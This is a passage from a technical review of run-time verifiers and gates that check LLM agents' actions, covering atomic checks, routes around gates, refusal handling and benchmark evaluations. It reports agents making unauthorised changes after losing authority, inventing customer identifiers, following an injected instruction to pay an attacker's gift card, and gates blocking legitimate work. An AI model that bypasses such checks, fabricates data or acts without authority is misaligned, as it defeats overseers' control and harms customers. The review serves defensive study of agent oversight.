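A sound verifier enforces only the rules it has, so all four conditions can hold even when the planner cancels order B instead of order A. Some designers explicitly exclude such cases from their guarantees. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from the company that develops the control system of that name, says the system does not guarantee that the agent's intentions are correct.

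Translating a rule into formal language can also change its meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A verifier could apply a mistranslated rule perfectly and still allow what the rule's author meant to forbid.

Steps that each comply with the rules can also do harm together. Suppose the shop bans any single automatic refund above $75, and the agent pays out $300 in four refunds of $75. All four pass. A verifier that records past refunds could enforce a limit on the total, which Schneider's result allows, but someone has to think of the limit first. The record also has to cover every place where refunds happen. If two agents keep separate counts, their combined refunds can exceed the limit even when each agent stays within it.

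A verifier that checks each step only when it begins can miss violations that happen later. Suppose a stove may not stay on unattended for more than ten minutes. A kitchen robot turns the stove on, leaves the room and starts a half-hour job that cannot be interrupted. No step breaks the rule when it begins, but the stove passes the ten-minute limit during the job, when the verifier has no action to refuse. To prevent this, the verifier would have to predict the consequences of the long job before allowing it, which requires a model of the environment like the one a shield uses.

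According to Dantas and colleagues, current run-time monitors for language-model agents guarantee safety only for single steps or short sequences. They rank the safety of whole plans among the most important open problems. They also give the evidence behind seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, so better studies could change these conclusions.

### When the facts change after the check

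Even accurate evidence can become outdated before the action runs. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a $4,800 claim. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the case now needs a senior reviewer.

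Checking again just before the payment shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the estimate could still change after the second check. The remedy is to make the check and the action a single atomic operation, which means no other program can change the relevant data partway through. A database can do this by locking a record, or by accepting a write only if the record still has the expected version number.

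*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents CommitGate, which is built around this principle. CommitGate collects signed facts from the services responsible for them and looks for one complete justification for the exact change the agent proposes. The service that makes the change then rechecks the justification in the same atomic operation as the write.

Santos-Grueiro tested 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised changes on three small systems. Without a gate, all 12 unauthorised changes took effect. With a second check of the resource just before the write, nine still did, including all three in which the approval disappeared after the first check. An atomic check blocked all 12 and let every authorised change through. An atomic check without CommitGate was equally safe as long as it enforced the same requirements, so the protection came from enforcing all of them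 atomically.

Sometimes one service holds the approval and another holds the data, so one lock cannot cover both. CommitGate then has the approval service issue a reservation, a permit for one exact change that works once and soon expires. The data service uses up the permit in the same operation as the write. This guarantee is slightly weaker because if someone withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the change can still go ahead until the permit expires.

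A verifier can also be unsound when every fact it uses is true and current, if it checks those facts separately. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. An approval for version 7 is still active, but the only approval for version 8 has been withdrawn. A verifier that checks separately for an active approval and for an approval matching the current version will find both, although no active approval covers version 8. CommitGate avoids this error by requiring all the facts to belong to the same approval.

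Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm a guarantee much like the any-planner argument. In his model, every change has a valid justification when it takes effect, provided that every write goes through the gate and each check is atomic. An unauthorised change becomes possible if a write bypasses the gate, or if the system relies on an earlier check after the justification has been withdrawn. An incomplete policy lets a forbidden change through even when the check is atomic.

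He also tested whether agents would notice that they had lost authority when no gate was in place. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, the agent lost this authority partway through and was not notified. GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of the runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent's tools could not have revealed the loss of authority. When the agents were notified, the counts fell to one and zero, respectively. Better information therefore prevents most of these errors in strong models, but an approval can still stop being valid after the agent's last check.

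Compared with a simpler gate that used the same reservations, CommitGate's atomic check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds. However, CommitGate rejected many requests when several programs competed. If 16 programs tried to change the same ticket at once, at most one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 requests out of date.

Physical systems have no equivalent of a database lock. AKR reads the equipment's sensors immediately before each action, and its safety theorem assumes that nothing changes between the reading and the action. That may be reasonable for a breaker at an empty lunar base, but a kitchen robot has to allow for a child walking in after the last camera image.

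### Routes around the gate

The PocketOS deletion took a route that had no gate. A check also fails if it approves one action and the system runs another. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product ran something the user's approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. One Cursor flaw hid some of a command's arguments from the user who approved it, and an OpenClaw flaw let a command approved for one directory run in another. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they show how such failures happen but not how common they are.

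The most direct way to close other routes is to keep the credentials away from the planner. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, only the component that carries out actions holds them, and it needs a current permission from the controller before each important action. An agent that writes its own request to the payment system therefore cannot log in. Someone still has to list every way of changing the data, including administrators' consoles and old software, because the guarantee does not cover any route missing from the list.

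Fatmi's system uses signed permits for the same purpose, and the executor rejects any action without one. In his tests, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got through. But he also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation. He defines coverage as the share of attempts that did not run without a valid permit, so taken literally, about seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced. He may be right, but the two results are hard to reconcile. The gap matters because the proof that safety holds for any planner requires every action to pass through the verifier.

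## What happens to the task after an action is refused

A refusal leaves the task unfinished. When the shop's gate stops the agent from cancelling order A before the identity check, the customer still wants the order cancelled. Whether it is cancelled depends on what information the gate returns to the agent and what the agent does next.

### Ways to continue

The planner usually revises its proposal. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guard returns a short reason with each refusal, and the agent proposes a new action from the same state. Revising is enough when the shop's agent has only skipped the identity check.

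Sometimes only the user can supply what a refused action was missing. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a tool's output and tries to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate refuses because the card is not on the customer's account and she has not confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks her, she confirms on a trusted screen, and the new request passes. The gate does not accept the planner's claim that she has already agreed.

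If revision keeps failing, the system can escalate to a person. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allows a set number of retries, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all of the guard's objections. Escalation only helps if someone has time to answer, and in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the gate with the fewest unsafe executions sent more than half of all cases to a person.

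A gate can also change an action and let it through. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tests a gate that can remove or mask sensitive fields. Of the 71 calls in its task specifications, 54 should pass after such changes, five should pass unchanged, two should wait and ten should fail. Agent-C goes further and generates a compliant tool call to replace a forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

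An action changed to comply with the rules may no longer do what the user wanted. Sankar and colleagues describe an agent that tries to spend 70 units when only 40 remain in the budget. Their repair program can reduce the amount to 40 and prove that the policy allows it, but only the task's designer can say whether a smaller purchase is any use to the customer. The program therefore considers only edits that the designer has marked as preserving the user's intent. It was tested on 252 saved refusals caused by a wrong value in the request, and found an edit that provably satisfies the policy for 88 of them, typically within two milliseconds. The program has not yet run inside a working agent.

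If none of these options works, the system can switch to a backup or stop. A stop is more useful when it comes with an explanation, as in the lunar rover's certified hold.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Stopping is safe for most of the shop's actions because leaving an order open for another hour does little harm. It may not be safe for the insulin delivery systems and self-driving cars in the *Guardian Angels* scenarios.

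The effect of refusing an action depends on what the system does without it. Suppose an agent that controls an insulin pump proposes a dose, and the verifier refuses because the glucose reading is an hour old. The refusal may prevent an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long, so repeated refusals also put the patient at risk. If the agent instead proposes pausing the pump because glucose is falling, a refusal leaves the pump delivering insulin.

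A moving vehicle has the same problem. If the verifier refuses a lane change, the car stays in its lane, which is usually safe unless the lane is about to end. If it refuses braking, the car keeps moving. Stopping completely is not always safe either, since a stationary car on a motorway may be in more danger than one that continues slowly to the hard shoulder.

The designer therefore has to treat the result of a refusal as an action and check it against the same rules. The check has to happen early, because a safe alternative may no longer exist by the time an action is refused. For example, a car that has pulled out to overtake needs enough room either to finish or to drop back.

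A verifier can ensure this by looking one step ahead. It allows an action only if the action breaks no rule and the resulting state still has a safe fallback, meaning something the system can keep doing without breaking a rule. If the starting state has such a fallback, every later state has one too, because the verifier either allows an action that preserves a fallback or refuses it, and the system then uses the fallback it already has. This argument holds for any planner, but it requires an accurate model of what each action leads to. Sha's Simplex architecture relies on the same idea.

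Stopping halfway can also cause trouble in the shop. If a customer wants to exchange order A for a larger size, the agent might cancel the order and then try to place a new one. If the gate refuses the new order because its price is too high, the customer is left with no order, although the agent has broken no rule. Checking both steps before the cancellation would avoid this.

The unsafe execution rate does not include harm caused by blocking an action, because it counts only actions that run. A missed insulin dose would count as a violation only if the rules required something to be done, such as giving a dose within a certain time. A gate that can only block actions cannot enforce such a rule, so the system also needs a component that can act by itself.

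### How *The Verifier Tax* measured whole tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how refusals affect whole customer-service tasks in tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates an airline and an online retailer. The agent receives a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database, while a second language model plays the customer. A run succeeds if the final state of the database matches a reference answer.

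The study compared three architectures:

- Tool-Calling has no verifier, and every call runs at once.
- Triad splits the work into three roles. One chooses the next step, one writes the tool call or reply, and one verifies it using general guidance, such as confirming the customer's identity before changing data.
- Triad-Safety is the same except that the verifier's instructions also include the company's procedural rules.

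In Triad and Triad-Safety, one model fills all three roles, so the verifier may make the same mistakes as the planner. Sah and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, and GLM-4-9B, which has nine billion. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times under each architecture, totaling 2,970 runs, which the study calls episodes.

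An audit program then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing data before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's explicit consent, and inventing data such as a customer number. This gives three rates:

success rate = runs that reach the goal ÷ all runs

safe success rate = runs that reach the goal with no violation ÷ all runs

unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate

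| Model and domain | Architecture | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success | Tokens, relative to Tool-Calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Tool-Calling | 22.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 1.0 |
| | Triad | 25.3% | 0.7% | 24.7% | 2.7 |
| | Triad-Safety | 23.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Tool-Calling | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 1.0 |
| | Triad | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 2.6 |
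| | Triad-Safety | 21.5% | 0.6% | 20.9% | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Tool-Calling | 28.7% | 0.7% | 28.0% | 1.0 |
| | Triad | 26.0% | 5.3% | 20.7% | 2.2 |
| | Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 20.7% | 2.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | Tool-Calling | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| | Triad | 5.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| | Triad-Safety | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.0 |

Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost of running it. The verified architectures used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling, and in most settings fewer than 5% of their runs were safe successes.

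The verifier did help in one setting, GLM-4-9B on airline tasks. Safe successes rose from one of 150 runs to eight with Triad and seven with Triad-Safety, while unsafe successes fell from 42 to 31 with both. Total successes fell slightly, from 43 to 39 and 38. In all four settings, safe success was at least as high with a verifier as without one, so the table does not support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduces safe success.

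### Why so few runs counted as safe

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted as many as 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals in retail. But only two of that model's 345 retail runs with Triad-Safety (0.6%) were safe successes. They attribute this to a "Safety-Capability Gap", in which the verifier detects a violation but the agent cannot find a permitted alternative.

The study's materials suggest a different explanation for much of the result. Nearly all of this model's retail violations were invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, the customer did not want to share her details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and continued. The audit counts this as a violation. But the verifier's instructions, which Sah and colleagues print in full, require it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because the agent obtains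 identifiers that way. The verifier therefore had to approve the calls in which the model could invent a customer.

The reported figures also cannot all refer to the same violations. The paper describes the 93.7% figure for invented data in GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs as a share of all episodes in one place and as a share of safety failures in another. It is more likely a share of all episodes, because the other two kinds of violation are at 0.0%, which would leave 6.3% of failures with no cause. In that case, about 970 of the model's 1,035 retail runs contain a violation. Each architecture had 345 of these runs, so each must have had at least 280 with violations.

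If the verifier had intercepted 94.1% of those violations, it would have rejected about 16 proposals for every one that got through, or roughly 4,500 in a single architecture. But the whole study recorded only 2,414 sequences of rejections, and over 95% of them contained just one rejection. The 94.1% must therefore rest on a narrower definition of a violation than the audit's. Sah and colleagues also describe the 94% as a share of proposals in some places and a share of episodes in others, which makes it hard to say what the verifier achieved.

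The audit may also be strict about what counts as unsafe. A run succeeds only if the database matches the reference, so an agent that succeeded at changing an order must have found the right order. Some unsafe successes may be runs in which the agent guessed a name, failed, and then got the customer's real details. Guessing a name is still a fault, but a smaller one than entering a stranger's account. Sah and colleagues cross-checked the audit program's labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test, and do not report any check by people.

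### Whether the refusals caused the failures

In the study, if the verifier rejects three proposals in the same turn, the system accepts the third anyway so that the run can continue. This rule seems like it could explain the low scores.

Sah and colleagues tested the effect of this rule by re-analysing the logs and counting every run with three rejections in a row as a failure. Only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached that point, and only one of them had gone on to succeed, so the rule hardly affects the success rates. Extra retries would probably not have helped, since the verifier gave the same reason all three times in these runs. The rule would still be a bad choice for a real shop, because it runs an action that the verifier has just rejected three times. The permanent block in *GuardianAgentBench* avoids this.

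The study also measures recovery, defined as the share of runs that succeed after at least one intervention. For GPT-OSS-20B with Triad-Safety on airline tasks, it was about 21%. That sounds low, but the same model succeeded in only 22.7% of airline runs when there was no verifier at all. Across all runs with a verifier, the success rates were:

| What happened during the run | Success rate |
|---|---|
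| No rejection and no tool error | 21.3% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% |
| Tool error only | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

Runs with a rejection succeeded almost as often as runs without one, while tool errors were associated with a larger drop in success rate. The table can't show cause and effect, because difficult tasks probably lead to more rejections and more tool errors. But it suggests that these two models failed mainly because the tasks were too hard for them.

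Dantas and colleagues instead attribute the low safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes after the verifier blocked the first one. But GPT-OSS-20B had about the same rate of unsafe success with no verifier, so its invented identifiers were not a reaction to being blocked. They also suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that models see few refusals in training, so each refusal puts them in a less familiar situation, where their errors may build up. As of August 2026, Dantas and colleagues had found no replication of the study, and they give its main finding their lowest certainty rating.

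Later work with stronger models had better results. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used 50 airline tasks from tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The verifier was again the same model as the agent, but it read the whole conversation, checked only calls that would change data, and told the agent what was missing. The number of tasks that the agent completed correctly on all four attempts rose from 23 to 29 for GPT-5.4, from 36 to 39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 24 to 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results for individual models are uncertain, but the pooled result supports an improvement.

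Most of the gain came from 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse a customer's request because the policy forbids it. On the other 26, which require a change to the database, the number of tasks each agent completed went from 5, 13 and 6 to 5, 15 and 6. The verifier did not prevent useful work, but it did little to help the agents finish it. ToolGuard, a gate made of fixed code that has no access to the conversation, cut Claude's count on these 26 tasks from 13 to 5 by blocking legitimate changes.

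These scores depend only on how a run ends, so they are closer to the success rate than to the safe success rate. A gate that blocks every action can also score well. *Veritas* (2026), which tests the scoring programs of several benchmarks, reports that on some tau²-bench tasks the scorer gives the same score to a correct run and a run in which the agent does nothing.

### What a refusal message should contain

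Zhu and colleagues, who tested agents with invalid payment proofs, also looked at what the agents did after the gate refused an action. The gate refused 257 actions, about 130 from Llama, 125 from Nemotron and two from GPT-5.4. After each refusal, the model received a new snapshot of the true state, which showed, for instance, that nobody had approved the expense. Each time, the model then chose a safe step that moved the task forward, such as asking for confirmation.

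This is far better than the recovery rates in *The Verifier Tax*, but the test was much easier. The model had to choose one sensible next step, whereas an agent in tau-bench had to finish the whole task. Zhu and colleagues also did not test refusals without the snapshot, so we can't tell how much the new information helped. Still, the result shows that even models that request unauthorised payments half the time can drop the request after a refusal that includes the snapshot.

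Sankar and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal on tau²-bench, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. A bare refusal said only that the call had not run. A fuller one also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange. Task success was 72.7% with no gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with fuller ones. The agents recovered 34 refused actions with bare refusals and 48 with fuller ones.

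The fuller message helped four of the five models, but the largest model's score fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, and runs could differ even before a refusal, so a difference of this size for one model may be due to chance. With either message, the gate lowered scores only slightly on average.

A useful message also tells the planner whether any revision could succeed. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) has separate messages for the two cases. The first asks the agent to consider a different tool. The second says the task itself is harmful and tells the agent to call no tools and explain why it cannot comply. The shop's agent needs the first kind of message after trying to cancel order A without the identity check, and the second kind after trying to cancel a stranger's order.

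Giving the planner a detailed reason for a refusal can cause problems. If the gate's reason is that an order belongs to another customer, and the agent repeats this to the user, a stranger learns that the order number is real. To avoid this, the gate can log the full reason and give the planner a vaguer one. Detailed reasons may also help a planner find wording that gets past a model judge. The planner's wording can't influence a fixed check that reads only the order database.

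Even strong models do not always recover from a detailed refusal. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative conversations, reports a recovery rate of 41.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 with the main version of PolicyGuard. The agent recovered every time with a fixed-code guard, but that guard blocked only three calls.

No message can help if the agent lacks permission for anything that would complete the task. On a second benchmark, DTap, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change it. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on ordinary telecom tasks, which needed no changes to data, stayed the same. The loss came from the permissions the experimenters chose, and an agent with suitable permissions would probably lose less.

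### What the checking costs

The token counts in *The Verifier Tax* overstate how many tokens verification alone uses, because Triad and Triad-Safety also add a separate planning step. Some runs also use far more tokens than the averages suggest. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the top 5% of runs by token use each took at least 355,000 tokens with Triad, compared with at least 129,000 with Tool-Calling.

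Whether the extra tokens are worthwhile depends on whether the company counts all successes or only safe ones. On those airline tasks, Triad-Safety used about two and a half times as many tokens per success as Tool-Calling. It used fewer per safe success, about 2.8 million compared with 8.7 million for Tool-Calling. The Tool-Calling figure is based on a single safe run, so the size of this advantage is very uncertain.

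Checking fewer actions is an easy way to save money. Sah and colleagues had the verifier review every reply and tool call, including greetings. PolicyGuard reviews only calls that would change data, which added an average of 0.91 model calls per conversation in *TACT-Bench*. A gate made of fixed code adds no model calls, but someone has to write it. Some checks, such as the lunar rover's measurements, take time instead of money.

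More checking also does not guarantee better work. SAGE's verifier did not change the correctness of household plans, and Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, found no gain in a small test of Praxa, his system for running agents. The test used 12 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and two versions of the agent attempted every task three times each. One version had no extra checks, while the other had a reliability layer that planned within a budget, verified its own work, saved checkpoints to return to, and tried to recover from failures.

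Each version passed 17 of 36 attempts. The reliability layer used 37% more input tokens and 51% more output tokens. It ran 42 rounds of verification and returned to a checkpoint 13 times. It raised the number of passes from zero to two on one task but lost one pass on each of two others.

A tie in such a small test does not show that the two versions are equally good. Even if all the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The reliability layer also combined several mechanisms, so the result does not show the effect of verification alone. The test measured whether the agent did the task well, so it is not evidence about safety.

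Creadore suggests that verification used part of the agent's budget and sometimes diverted it from an approach that was working. The agent and its verifier were also the same model, so some errors could pass both. He proposes running the more resource-intensive checks only for a visible reason, such as a failed test, a tool error, contradictory evidence or a high-risk change.

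## How to design an evaluation that keeps the two scores apart

Creadore's test could not isolate the effect of verification. An evaluation can do so by testing the planner with nothing blocked, testing verifiers on saved proposals, and only then running the two together. For the online shop, the protocol might look like this:

1. Before any run, write down the safety rules and, for each task, which steps count as right.
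2. Run each planner in a sandbox copy of the shop with the verifier in record-only mode, in which it logs a verdict on every proposal but blocks nothing.
3. Send the saved proposals through every verifier, each with a copy of the shop's records at that moment.
4. Run every planner with every verifier on the same tasks, with blocking switched on.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with planted mistakes in the proposals and planted errors in the records.
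6. Score everything with people or a program that do not use the verifier's verdicts.

With two planners, three verifiers and 60 tasks attempted five times each, step 2 takes 600 runs and step 4 takes 1,800. This is affordable for customer-service tasks. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) paid roughly $100 in model fees for 2,160 such runs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

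### What each round measures

The log has to include blocked proposals, because without them nobody can calculate the unsafe proposal rate or the miss rate. Each entry needs the exact call, the facts the verifier received, its verdict and reason, whether the call ran, and what changed. Im stores rejected drafts in the log but keeps them out of the conversation, so the simulated customer never reacts to them.

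The record-only round measures planning correctness and the unsafe proposal rate. It has to take place in a sandbox because unsafe actions are executed. After the first one, the planner is in a situation that a good verifier would have prevented, so it helps to report the unsafe proposal rate both overall and up to the first violation in each run.

Record-only mode can also reveal faults in the verifier before it blocks real work. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker meant to catch fabricated text that flagged a legitimately repetitive star-rating field on its first day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the checker flagged nothing in the following 26 days. This suggests that false alarms had become rare, but it doesn't show how many problems the checker missed. As with Google's dry-run mode, someone has to check the logged verdicts before they can be used to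 calculate error rates. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) adds that disagreements between two policies can point to cases worth reviewing but do not replace this check.

In the replay round, every verifier receives the same proposals, so any difference in the results comes from the verifiers. Replay is exact for fixed rules. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compared checking finished logs with simulated checking before each call, and the decisions matched on all 2,975 calls. A model judge can change its verdict on identical input, so it should judge each proposal several times. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks that can also be replayed. In each attack, a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one, which tests whether a verifier takes earlier steps into account.

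A useful baseline is a verifier that blocks the same share of proposals at random. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind. The shop's verifier blocks 11.4% of proposals and stops 96 of the 100 unsafe ones, while a random verifier blocking at the same rate would stop about 11.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested guards for cases where a record changes after an agent reads it but before the agent writes. Some changes, such as a failed validation, make the action unsafe, while others, such as an audit note, are harmless. The table shows results for 3,520 scripted decisions per guard.

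| The guard blocks a write if | Unsafe writes | Blocks after harmless changes | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 0 | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version number has changed | 0 | 80% | 38.1% |
| A safety condition no longer holds | 0 | 0% | 74.4% |

The three guards tie on safety but differ widely in how much work they allow. Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 saved proposals from three small language models, which exposed a flaw in one guard. That guard compared the record's version with the version number the model had written in its request. It allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions overall and in 14.7% for Phi-4-mini, which often wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. If the record had meanwhile advanced to that number, the check passed. The scripted proposals always contained the number shown to the agent, so they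 could not expose this flaw.

Replay cannot show how a planner responds to a refusal. In the shop's example, the verifier refuses 96 unsafe proposals and admits 4. Suppose the planner rewords half of the refused proposals and tries each once more, and the verifier misses 20% of them. About 14 unsafe actions then run, while multiplying the two original rates gives a prediction of 4. A helpful refusal message could instead lead the planner to drop its other unsafe proposals, which would make the prediction too high. Only the round with blocking switched on measures the real rate, and it has to cover every planner-verifier pair because planners respond to refusals differently.

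### Planting faults at known rates

A good planner makes so few unsafe proposals that its normal runs hardly test the verifier. The verifier would have to catch about 300 independent unsafe proposals in a row for the result to show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 1%. If 0.4% of a planner's proposals are unsafe, it would need to make about 75,000 proposals to produce that many unsafe ones.

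An evaluator can collect faulty cases much faster by planting them. It could replace 5% of the shop agent's proposals with cancellations that skip the identity check or use a stranger's order number. To test false evidence, it could give the verifier the wrong owner for 1% of orders, then 5%, while still scoring against the true records. Huang and colleagues tested the lunar rover with corrupted plans, inventory entries and sensor readings.

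Results on planted faults need their own line in the report because these faults may be easier or harder to catch than the planner's own. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that a guardrail missed 31.2% of violations (recall 0.688) on a deliberately difficult test set. About 27% of its blocks were mistaken (precision 0.733). The paper warns against applying either figure to ordinary traffic. If violations were rarer there and the error rates stayed the same, a larger share of the blocks would be mistaken.

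An evaluator can also check the tests by deliberately breaking the verifier. Zheng and colleagues removed one condition at a time from the guard that had allowed no unsafe writes. In simulation with one of their models, Qwen3-4B, unsafe writes rose to 8.3% of decisions without the permission and policy condition, 6.8% without the operational condition and 4.2% without the check for duplicates. The tests therefore included cases that depended on each of the three. If removing a condition leaves the count at zero, no test case depended on that condition, so the original zero was not evidence that it worked.

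A planner that keeps trying until something passes is still a harder test for a verifier than random faults are. When a verifier acts as a gate, Wan and colleagues recommend searching for inputs it wrongly accepts, because one such weakness can make the gate useless. None of the accuracy figures in their survey came from tests that included such a search.

### Ground truth the verifier did not supply

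If the scorer reuses the verifier's verdicts, every unsafe execution the verifier misses counts as safe. The shop's four unsafe executions would disappear from the results, and any verifier would have a miss rate of zero. A scorer that shares the verifier's rules or database will also miss any violation they overlook. Althoubi avoided this by specifying the correct result of each file edit in advance, and Bui and colleagues by scoring plans with an outside simulator.

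Zheng and colleagues wrote their scorer separately from the guards and had it read the database's own log of changes. They also tested five hazards that the best guard's conditions did not cover, and the guard blocked none of them. A scorer that used the guard's conditions would have scored all five writes as safe.

People can supply the ground truth where no program can, but they should label the runs before seeing any automated verdict. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had annotators judge 106 web-browsing runs twice, first without an automated score and then with it. The annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. The scorer had probably found real mistakes that the annotators had missed. But the revised labels are no longer independent of the scorer, so its agreement with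 them overstates its accuracy.

Rosset and colleagues also found that when a model writes and applies the scoring criteria in a single step, it fits the criteria to what the agent did, so they have the model write the criteria from the task alone. The list of right steps in the shop should be written the same way.

### Four scores for the same 2,160 runs

Im measured how much the choice of evaluator matters on tau²-bench. Two agent models attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks three times under each of four gate settings. Four evaluators then scored every run:

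- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the required actions with a reference answer.
- A model judge reads the conversation and the tool calls.
- A second judge is the same, except that it also receives the company's policy.
- A boundary check compares two facts, whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one took place.

Native scoring and the first judge agreed on only 56.2% of runs. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a run twice, so the disagreement was not random. In most of the disagreements, the judge passed a run that native scoring failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed native scoring. In one of those 929 runs, the conversation ended politely, but the agent had cancelled a reservation against policy, which left the database wrong.

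To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing any scores. The agent had made a forbidden change in 11 of these runs. Every judge in the table received the full conversation, including the stronger judges that Im tested on the same runs.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
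|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Boundary check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it catch every forbidden change, but it then also marked most of the correct runs as failures. The policy made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini.

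The boundary check's perfect result on forbidden changes follows from the definitions, because a run counted as one of the 11 only if the task called for no change and the agent made one, which is what the check detects. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which people judged the agent's decision about changing data wrong for any reason. The boundary check caught 24 of these and native scoring caught 40. Most of the runs the check missed contained an expected change with the wrong content or timing. The check would also pass the shop agent's cancellation of order B, because the task called for a cancellation and one took place.

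None of the four main evaluators judged policy compliance well. They matched the human labels 59.5% to 67.2% of the time, while a rule that always answers "compliant" would have matched 68.8%. The labels are uncertain too, since the two human labelers agreed on only 65.0% of runs at first. Agreement rose to 74.2% after they decided to judge only the final state and ignore mistakes the agent had corrected. That standard is looser than execution safety, which counts a violation even if the agent later repairs it.

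The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, which occurred in 60 of the 540 runs without a gate. In retail runs with GPT-4.1, the strictest gate tended to make results worse. Compared with no gate, it turned 17 correct outcomes into failures and four failures into correct outcomes on the boundary check, but this difference was not significant after correction for the study's eight comparisons.

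Im traced two of these retail failures to the evidence given to the gate's verifier, which included only the first 800 characters of each message. Of the retail tool results, 59.4% were longer than that. In one run, the order's status began at character 950, so the verifier kept rejecting a legitimate change because it could not confirm the status. In the other, the summary left out the customer's identity check. After three rejections the agent gave up, and the log recorded a completed conversation with no blocked action. A count of final blocks would have missed this failure, so the log should include every rejection and the exact text the verifier received. Im did not measure how many other failures had the same cause.

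### Process, outcome and safety

Rosset and colleagues give each web-browsing run two scores. The process score is the share of points the agent earns on a list of criteria, without penalties for obstacles it could not control. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. Likewise, a planner should keep its credit when the verifier wrongly blocks a correct step.

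The gap between the scores can be large. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded in 63.5% of runs when scored on process and 39.9% when scored on outcome. The benchmark's own scorer gave 62.5%, which is far too high as an estimate of the share of satisfied users.

Both scores come from the team's automated scorer, the Universal Verifier, which evaluates finished runs and does not block anything. On two sets of human-labelled runs, it passed 1% and 8% of the runs that people marked as failed outcomes, compared with 45% and 60% for the older WebVoyager scorer. But the Universal Verifier also failed nearly a third of the runs that people counted as successes, so the 39.9% figure is probably too low.

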